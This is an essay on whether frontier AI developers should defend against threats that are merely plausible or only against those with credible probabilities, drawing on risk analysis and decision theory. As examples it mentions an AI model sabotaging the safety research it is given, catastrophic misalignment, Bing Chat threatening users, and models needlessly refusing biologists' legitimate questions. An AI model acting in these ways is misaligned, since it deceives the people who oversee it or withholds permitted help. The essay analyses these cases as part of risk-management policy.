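# Plausibility and Probability as Standards for Choosing Which AI Threats to Defend Against

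## What has to be decided, and what "plausible" and "probable" mean

A company that builds frontier models (highly capable general-purpose AI models) has to decide which catastrophes its safeguards must be able to prevent. The team making this decision can describe many more disasters than it has the money and testing time to study, so it draws up a list of threats. Colleagues, outside testers and regulators later judge the safeguards against that list. Much of the disagreement over what belongs on it is about which standard to use. One standard admits any severe threat with a plausible path from the AI system to the harm, while another admits only threats whose probability somebody can credibly estimate.

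### What depends on the list

Each entry on the list is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by what steps, and how large the harm would be. A threat scenario is one specific sequence of events within a threat model. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a scenario should name what starts the sequence, state the conditions that must already hold, give the later events in causal order, mark the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and end in a definite harm. Security engineers use "threat modelling" for the study of what could attack a system, but in AI the term often covers what the system could do to others, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

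Three kinds of document take their threats from the list. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones, support each with evidence, and look for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. A red-team scope lists the attackers, goals and methods that a developer asks its testers to simulate when they attack a model. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model poses them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards.

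A threat that the team leaves out will probably stay out, because testers aren't told to try it and the safety case contains no claim about it. Touzet and colleagues stress that a safety case collects the minimum evidence for a credible argument and does not map every route to harm. They cite safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive case can hide failure scenarios that nobody has examined.

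### Admitting a threat, spending on it, and stopping

Arguments about which threats to defend against tend to conflate three decisions: whether to consider a threat at all, how much to spend on it compared with the others, and when the defence is good enough. Established risk-management standards separate tasks in much the same way. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, identification finds and describes risks, analysis estimates their severity and likelihood, and evaluation compares the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand.

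Admission requires the least work of these decisions. It commits the team to some analysis, which may rule the threat out by showing with enough confidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the threat cannot occur. Touzet and colleagues follow the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell in holding that a coherent account of how a harm comes about must precede any robust estimate of its likelihood. A team that refuses to look at a threat until it has a probability may therefore never do the work needed to estimate one.

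Plausibility runs into trouble at the next decision. Two threats that both have a plausible path come out equal under that standard, however different their chances, and a budget has to be divided somehow. The usual tool for dividing it is expected loss, the size of each harm multiplied by its probability and summed over the possible harms:

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here each p is the probability of one scenario and each c is the size of its consequence. Calculating the sum requires a value for each p.

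The decision to stop adding safeguards concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Some risk always remains, and *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. For aviation, Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A judgement of plausibility could not replace that rule, because a crash remains plausible however good the aircraft is. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of a numerical limit like this. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and leave out external factors, such as who is likely to attack, which makes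 it harder for developers to justify and calibrate their safeguards.

A standard can therefore work for one of the decisions and fail for another. Rejecting plausibility as a guide to spending is not in itself a reason to reject it as a test for admission.

### Possible, plausible, probable

Scenario planners have not settled what "plausible" and "probable" mean. In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, Ruud van der Helm (2006) observed that practitioners often used the three terms interchangeably and argued for a careful distinction. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) instead aimed to dissolve some of the distinctions that planners had accepted for decades. In *Understanding "plausibility"*, Urueña López (2019) still found no consensus on what plausibility meant or how to apply it, although the field treated it as a test that every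 scenario had to pass.

One rival definition of "plausible" depends on probability. CLICCS, a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, calls a future possible if it is consistent with the scientific understanding of the climate and of society. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines plausible futures as the possible ones that researchers expect to unfold "with appreciable probability". Under this definition, people would need some view of an AI threat's probability before calling it plausible, so the two standards would merge and there would be no dispute over which to use.

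In this dispute, "plausible" has to mean something different from "probable". A threat is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can identify a causal path to the harm that fits what is known, even if no one can say how likely it is. "The model might somehow end civilisation" describes only a possibility, because it gives an outcome without any steps leading to it. Other writers define the term differently. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "plausibility" to mean the strength and direction of the evidence.

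"Probable" can also confuse readers, because in everyday speech it means more likely than not. Under the stricter standard for AI threats, a threat must have a credible probability, meaning a probability, or a narrow range of probabilities, supported by evidence that informed critics would accept as a basis for decisions. That probability may be tiny. Airliner crashes, for example, are very improbable, and we have excellent evidence of how improbable they are. We may lack such evidence for an AI catastrophe. One expert might put the probability at one in ten and another at one in a million, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

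The probability range has to be narrow, because a wide one can leave it unclear which of two threats should come first. Suppose, using invented figures, that one threat would cost $10 million and has an even chance of occurring this year, so its expected loss is $5 million. A second threat would cost $100 billion, and its probability is somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100, so its expected loss is between $1 million and $1 billion. The second threat could therefore deserve anywhere from a fifth of the attention that the first one gets to two hundred times as much.

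### Risk and uncertainty

Much of this argument still relies on a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People face risk when they know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. Under uncertainty, they generally cannot form such a group because the situation is too close to unique.

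In Knight's examples, anyone can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't work out a building's chance of burning that way, but can count fires among many buildings and so turn the danger into a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few similar cases exist to count, and has to fall back on an estimate. The manufacturer faces what is now called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the outcomes but have no well-supported probability for them.

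Knight's work supports opponents of quantification less than his reputation suggests. He thought counted cases and pure estimates differed only in degree, since no situation is absolutely unique. He also held that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because that person forms an estimate, expresses it as a fraction and acts on it. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, goes further and argues that Knight's "uncertainty" simply meant subjective probability, that Knight envisioned a scientific way of quantifying it, and that later writers have often invoked "deep uncertainty" to disable quantification. Knight did offer "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty, but he also called it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. Citing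 him therefore does not settle whether an AI developer should put numbers on an unprecedented threat.

### Three things that a probability can be

The statement "there is a 2 percent chance" may report any of several quite different things, and a critic needs to know which.

A probability may describe a frequency. Aven and colleagues define a frequentist probability as the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation could be repeated forever. Nobody can observe infinitely many repetitions, so analysts estimate the fraction from the cases they have.

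A probability may be a personal degree of belief. Aven and colleagues offer two ways to define such a probability. In the first, a person who gives an event a probability of 2 percent is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 2 percent of the balls are red. In the second, that person would be equally willing to buy or sell, for two cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Any event can have a probability in this sense, including one that has never happened.

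The figure may also come from a model, in which an analyst splits a scenario into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. Touzet and colleagues cite one such formula for AI, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if someone does. The arithmetic is sound, but the accuracy of the result depends on the inputs, which may be frequencies, beliefs or a mixture. If each of the three probabilities could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 27.

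*Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes a person's confidence in a claim from the degree to which the evidence objectively supports it. An expert may sincerely be 2 percent confident in a claim even when the evidence supports no particular figure. Requiring a credible probability means requiring that the evidence support the figure, not just that an expert sincerely believe it.

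An analysis can also fall between describing a path to harm and giving a full probability. Paté-Cornell ranked six levels of analysis, and Touzet and colleagues recommend this ranking for AI. At the lowest level, an analyst only identifies the hazard. The next four levels give a worst case, a plausible upper bound on the damage, a single best estimate, and a curve showing the probability of each amount of loss. The highest level gives a family of such curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or data sources disagree. A developer can use different levels for different threats.

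### Three scenarios

Three threats, in general outline, cover most of the range.

In AI-assisted fraud, a criminal uses a model to deceive people into handing over money or passwords. Many cases have been recorded, so an analyst can start from frequencies, though these are imperfect. Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may over-represent the events that attract the most attention. Past counts may also mislead once models improve. Still, the analyst's position is close to that of Knight's insurer estimating how many buildings will burn.

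In the second scenario a novice, someone without specialist training, uses an AI model to obtain a known biological weapon. Analysts can describe the path step by step and test how much an AI model helps with some of the steps. Almost no completed cases are on record, so any probability for the whole path has to come from a risk model, with expert judgement filling most of the gaps.

The third is sabotage by the AI system. A company uses a model to do safety research, and the model undermines that research, so that the company comes to trust systems it should not. Here too, people can describe a path to catastrophe, but no catastrophic case exists. Ziosi and colleagues name the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring loss-of-control risks, which include this scenario. Developers also cannot calculate a model's behaviour from its design, as an engineer might for a machine,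 because they have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Any probability given for this scenario is therefore mostly a degree of belief at present.

### Two ways to be wrong

A team can leave out a real threat or defend against one that never comes. The first mistake is easiest to make when the past looks like a safe guide. Derbyshire (2025) observes in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that people routinely see the future as a continuation of the past, and wants official risk assessments to go beyond probability and make the potential for surprise explicit.

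Defending against a threat that never comes does less visible harm. The company delays a useful product, its model refuses legitimate questions from biologists, or its best testers spend a year testing for sabotage while fraud grows. This error is also hard to detect afterwards, because when no attack comes, the company can't tell whether its safeguards deterred one or there was never an attacker. Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against both dismissing concerns about loss of control and diverting resources to it from risks with stronger evidence.

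How people weigh these errors goes a long way towards explaining which of four positions they take.

- A developer should defend only against threats with credible probabilities, because without them it cannot tell a serious danger from an imaginative story.
- A developer should give every threat a probability, using an openly subjective one where data are missing, and let expected loss direct its effort.
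- A developer should defend against any severe threat that has a plausible path, whether or not anyone can say how likely it is.
- A developer should use plausibility to decide which threats go on the list and probability, however rough, to rank them once they are there.

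## The case for defending only against threats with credible probabilities

Supporters of the strictest standard argue that teams have limited money and testing time. People can imagine an AI model setting off a pandemic, a bank run or a war, and each scenario has dozens of variants. Supporters fear that if a team doesn't require evidence, whoever comes up with the most imaginative scenarios will set its priorities.

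Governments face the same shortage. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes the simplest criticism of it, which is that a society that takes costly steps against every risk, however improbable, will quickly impoverish itself.

### Counting, theory and judgement

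Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody has a credible probability for human extinction caused by AI. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. They point out that stating a number doesn't make it credible. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or appealing to an expert's judgement.

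Car insurers estimate risk from accidents among similar drivers. The choice of comparison group might shift the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know. They concede that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no comparison group is ever uniquely correct.

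Theory lets astronomers estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any they have seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Physics also gives a rough size at which an asteroid would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Astronomers can make these estimates because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable model exists for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

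Forecasters are left with judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Published estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI differ by orders of magnitude.

### Why a good track record is not enough

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why such a record doesn't justify trust in forecasts of rare disasters. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never gives a probability below 1 percent, and so would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of ten thousand. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each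 would have to make before F's better score became apparent.

G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of the events have true probabilities below the floor, and G's errors on those events worsen its score only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage is about ε². Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so the average score over N forecasts fluctuates by about √(0.1/N). For that fluctuation to be much smaller than ε², N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, reduces the advantage to about ε³ and raises the required number of forecasts to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

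These figures apply when the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. That is still a very large number for one person to make.

The scoring also encourages forecasters to overestimate rare risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who overestimates a rare event receives almost no penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect selection bias too, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting or safety research. They acknowledge reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom bear the burden of proof.

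### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor base this burden of proof on the principle that a liberal government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They confine their argument to public policy and say that forecasts may be useful to companies. A developer that adds sabotage by its own model to what its red team tests for restricts nobody's freedom, so anyone who wants to apply their argument to that decision has to base it on the cost of the testing instead.

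Their alternative appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay defines a risk as speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. For Narayanan and Kapoor, speculative risks include catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results.

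Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to such risks is resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever happens later. Governments would fund research on AI risks, require developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. They would also strengthen defences where attacks happen. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether or not a model wrote it, and checks on purchases of dangerous biological materials work against terrorists with or without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

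*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asks for a stronger justification when a measure acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification, while a government veto over new models would need a lot.

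### Safeguards can also do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse requests to find security flaws may leave defenders worse off. The refusals take a tool away from the people who repair flaws, while determined attackers can train their own models. They also argue that restrictions concentrate power. If only a few companies may build advanced models, a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it, and only those companies' employees have the access needed for the deepest safety research.

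Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when policy restricts access to AI. A critic who demands a credible probability of catastrophe before accepting a safeguard should therefore be careful about rejecting it because of losses that are also unmeasured.

Sunstein objects to strong precaution on logical grounds, because safeguards also do harm. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must pass a minimal test of scientific plausibility, so this version resembles a plausibility standard that requires controlling every threat judged plausible.

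The controls themselves create risks that pass the same test. Requiring long trials of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos cause cancer. Even the expense of a rule may lead to deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory expense, by which a $200 million rule might cause nearly thirty deaths. He doesn't endorse the figure, but the principle requires only a plausible risk, so taken literally it forbids both adopting the rule and going without it.

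The same conflict arises when a developer considers withholding a model that could help a terrorist but could also help find a medicine. It doesn't arise in the same way when the developer is only deciding whether to study the threat, because a week of testing rarely endangers anyone. Sunstein himself calls weaker forms of precaution unobjectionable. Weak evidence might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He also thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected loss is one death.

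### Ignoring very small probabilities

Even a team with a probability for every threat could end up spending most of its budget on one improbable catastrophe. If the team ranks threats by expected loss, a large enough harm outweighs everything else no matter how unlikely it is. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. If the promised reward is big enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

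The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, regardless of what is at stake. Risk analysts call such a cut-off a de minimis principle. It would let a safety team ignore remote possibilities without arguing about how bad they would be.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that ignoring risks below a probability cut-off either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including the certain death of a person, or requires more information than ordinary people have. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and a chemical gives each of 20 million people a one-in-two-million chance of dying. Every individual risk falls below the cut-off, yet about ten people will die. The regulator could add up the risks before applying the cut-off, but then somebody has to identify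 all the risks that belong together. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dividing one threat model into a thousand scenarios and dismissing each as too unlikely.

A rule that ignores probabilities below a cut-off can also rank a worse option equal to a better one. For example, it would rank two playground paints equally if they were identical except that one added a tiny chance of cancer. Supporters of the rule could use small probabilities to break ties, but then they would no longer be ignoring those probabilities.

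Other writers have tried to repair or defend the idea. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith would ignore possibilities that are highly abnormal (roughly, those that would call for a special explanation if they happened). A particular ticket winning the lottery is very improbable but not abnormal. Aven and Seif defend the cut-off as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) examine their defence in a reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

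Giving up the cut-off also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three unattractive results. Under a reckless theory, one should trade a safe good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a timid theory, one should turn down arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A developer can't escape the problem just by rejecting cut-offs, and a developer that adopts one has to choose the number and defend it.

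### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The argument about credible evidence became a practical matter in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. That September, Narayanan and sixteen other researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, and warned that significant legislation might otherwise do more harm than good.

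They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. This would stop developers from blaming a model for instructions that anyone can find online. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a new model capability, with responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

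In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that demanding evidence first can delay the work that would produce it. Developers hold much of the information and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because the records may help someone sue them. A clean record also doesn't prove much about rare accidents. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

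Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on deploying a model, but they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind now. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. All of these can begin before anyone knows which risks are serious, and they burden developers much less than a ban would.

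Casper and colleagues are suspicious of calls to wait because of how such calls were used in the past. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy used similar language in 1990. They also complain that five of the seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. A conflict of interest is a reason to read an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and the tobacco companies' bad faith doesn't show that every request for evidence is a delaying tactic.

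The two groups agree on more in practice than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want testing before release, reports of harm afterwards and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues object that the statement gives regulators no definite role in these measures and that its milestones are too vague to tell when they have been met.

### A missing probability is not a low one

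Suppose nobody can say whether a threat has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A rule that excludes the threat because it has no estimate treats its probability as zero, when it might be one in ten. The rule also rewards ignorance, because a developer that studies a danger and estimates its probability at one in a thousand has to defend against it, while a competitor that never studies it can ignore it.

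The strictest version of the position treats threats without a credible probability as if they were improbable. It keeps AI-assisted fraud and discards sabotage by an AI system, although nothing shows that sabotage is improbable. Its supporters can reply that they don't claim sabotage is unlikely, but can't compare it with other threats when they divide the budget. That is a fair reason to hold back from expensive safeguards, but a poor one for refusing research that might produce an estimate.

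A cut-off for small probabilities avoids the mistake if someone has shown that the probability falls below it. A well-supported upper limit is enough to show this, even without an exact figure. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that we sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. That is reasonable when the evidence shows that a probability is tiny but can't show how tiny, but not when the probability might be one in ten.

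The milder views are more convincing. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policies and want more research on extreme risks in the meantime. Sunstein's sliding scale also allows research on a danger before anyone can measure it. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, he accepts that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes, possibly including those of AI.

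Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify. They conclude from the lack of credible probabilities that governments have no justification for restricting AI, not that the risk is low. But in 2024 they asked for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader of the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their 2025 essay partly meets this objection by preferring policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. It makes an exception for open model releases, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these releases cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely or there will be enough warning. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, and the forecasters at the AI Futures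 Project reject the slow spread of advanced AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

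## The case for giving every threat a probability

A developer that releases an open-weight model and plans to change course if trouble appears is betting that it will have enough warning. Bayesians think every decision about a threat is such a bet, including a decision not to defend against it. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, to be revised as evidence arrives, and on this view any scenario can be given one. A team that decides not to defend against a threat has in effect judged it too improbable to justify the effort, so it should write that judgement down where others can check it.

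Bayesians also doubt that data ever remove the need for judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. Even with full weather records for the region, she has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to the day of her climb.

### The break-even probability

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. If p is the annual probability of the loss without the safeguard, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by

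0.5 × p × $100 billion = p × $50 billion

It pays for itself when this saving is more than $50 million, so the break-even probability is

$50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.001, or 0.1 percent a year

Under the expected-loss rule, the developer buys the safeguard if p is above 0.1 percent and declines it if p is below. The team only needs to judge whether p is above or below 0.1 percent, so it doesn't need an exact value.

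A developer that refuses the safeguard may therefore believe that p is below 0.1 percent. Or it might accept that p is 1 percent and refuse because most of the $100 billion would fall on other people, or because it has a better use for the money. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which, so the refusal reveals less about probability than Bayesians sometimes suggest. This is a good reason to ask the developer for its estimate of p.

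### Ramsey's bets

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out how a bet could reveal someone's probability for a one-off event. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate the method with a bet that pays $100 if Donald Trump wins re-election. John names a price, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the bet at that price. If John thinks the bet is worth $25, Patrick could make him sell too cheaply if he names $10, or overpay if he names $40. John's safest price is therefore $25, which corresponds to a probability of 25 percent.

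Prices for different bets also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose an analyst would pay $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if an AI system commits serious sabotage this decade, and $80 for a ticket that returns $100 if none does. An opponent can sell the analyst both tickets for $110 and pay out only $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that people can avoid Dutch books if and only if their prices obey the rules of probability.

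The proof leaves the analyst free to choose almost any number. Prices of $2 and $98 are just as coherent as $60 and $40, so coherence can't make a probability credible to anyone else. The game also forces people to name one price for both buying and selling. Outside the game, someone might buy the sabotage ticket only below $10 and sell it only above $40. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, using a version of the Dutch book argument in which the bets come one after another. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with inexact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

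### Savage's theorem

Ramsey and de Finetti's method works only when the stakes are small compared with the bettor's wealth, so it is an awkward basis for decisions about catastrophes. The statistician Leonard Savage removed this limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from people's preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on facts they are unsure of, such as whether it will rain. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they had a probability for every event and a utility, a number for how much they value it, for every outcome. They choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities.

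Completeness, the axiom that matters most here, requires that for any two acts, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Supporters of the strictest standard reject this when they say they can't compare spending on fraud with spending on sabotage. Bayesians answer that the team has to divide its budget anyway. It does, but people can make a forced choice arbitrarily, without thinking either option is better or that the two are equally good.

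Savage's sure-thing principle is easier to accept. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explain that Savage used this informal idea to motivate two of his formal axioms. One of them implies that if two safeguards lead to the same outcome whenever nobody attacks, a team should choose between them by comparing what happens when somebody does.

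Another axiom separates belief from value. Someone who would choose one horse over another for a $100 prize should choose the same horse for a $200 prize. Likewise, a team shouldn't consider a threat more probable just because it would do more damage.

People often break these axioms. The economist Maurice Allais found that most people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. No set of utilities fits both choices. Savage at first chose as most people do, then reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee observe that the sure-thing principle requires only that the two choices be consistent, so it gave him no reason to change the second rather than the first.

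Even a safety team that accepts every axiom gets less from the theorem than it needs. In the worked example, one team might put the annual probability at 0.01 percent and decline the safeguard while another puts it at 1 percent and buys it, and both could satisfy Savage's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities derived from a person's choices need not be that person's actual beliefs. The theorem also does not require anyone to minimise expected loss in dollars. A company that would go bankrupt from a $100 billion loss could reasonably buy the safeguard at a probability below 0.1 percent.

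### What more information would be worth

Experts may be willing to say only that the annual probability lies between 0.01 and 1 percent. The safeguard's benefit is then between $5 million and $500 million a year, and the break-even point falls inside the range. To reach a decision, a Bayesian team has to say how much weight each part of the range deserves. Here is the calculation if it gives equal weight to three values:

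| Annual probability | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit after the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | −$45 million |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $0 |
| 1% | $500 million | $450 million |
| Average: 0.37% | $185 million | $135 million |

On average the safeguard is well worth buying. Learning the true value would help only if it turned out to be 0.01 percent, in which case the team could cancel the safeguard and save $45 million. The team gives that a one-in-three chance, so the information is worth at most $15 million a year.

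If the team instead gives 90 percent of the weight to 0.01 percent and the rest to 1 percent, the average probability is 0.109 percent and the net benefit is only $4.5 million. Buying is still right, but the team now has a 90 percent chance of wasting $45 million, so learning the true value would be worth $40.5 million. Research is worth more here because the decision is so close.

Real studies can mislead. Suppose the team gives equal weight to true probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, and considers a study whose chances of a reassuring result are 90, 50 and 10 percent respectively. Under Bayes' rule, the team multiplies each weight by the corresponding chance and rescales the results so that they add up to one. After a reassuring result, the average falls from 0.37 to 0.106 percent, which is still above the break-even point. The team would buy the safeguard whatever the study found,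 so the study is worth nothing for this decision. If the chances were 95, 50 and 5 percent instead, a reassuring result would lower the average to 0.073 percent and the team would cancel the safeguard. That study would be worth $6.75 million a year.

### Working with weak evidence

The weights for new AI threats come mostly from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend questioning these experts through formal procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They also recommend training experts to match their stated confidence to how often they are right, and choosing panels varied enough for individual biases to cancel out.

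The method used to combine the experts' answers can by itself determine whether the safeguard is worth its cost. If one expert says 0.01 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary average is 0.505 percent, and the safeguard is worth about five times its cost. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.1 percent, so the safeguard only breaks even. The ordinary average also gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If ninety-nine experts say zero and one says 10 percent, the average is still 0.1 percent.

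For a scenario with several steps, an analyst can give each step a range of probabilities and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. The analyst also has to account for events that affect one another. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that treats phishing attempts as independent. Real attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so the model would underestimate their chance of eventually succeeding.

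A team should also report how robust each probability estimate is. Suppose it estimates the annual probability of a large fraud at 0.37 percent from thousands of cases, and reaches the same figure for sabotage from three guesses. If the two harms are equal in size, the expected losses are identical. But one new experiment might change the sabotage estimate tenfold and would hardly affect the fraud estimate. The team therefore has reason to review sabotage sooner and to prefer sabotage safeguards that are easy to expand or cancel.

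### False precision and missing scenarios

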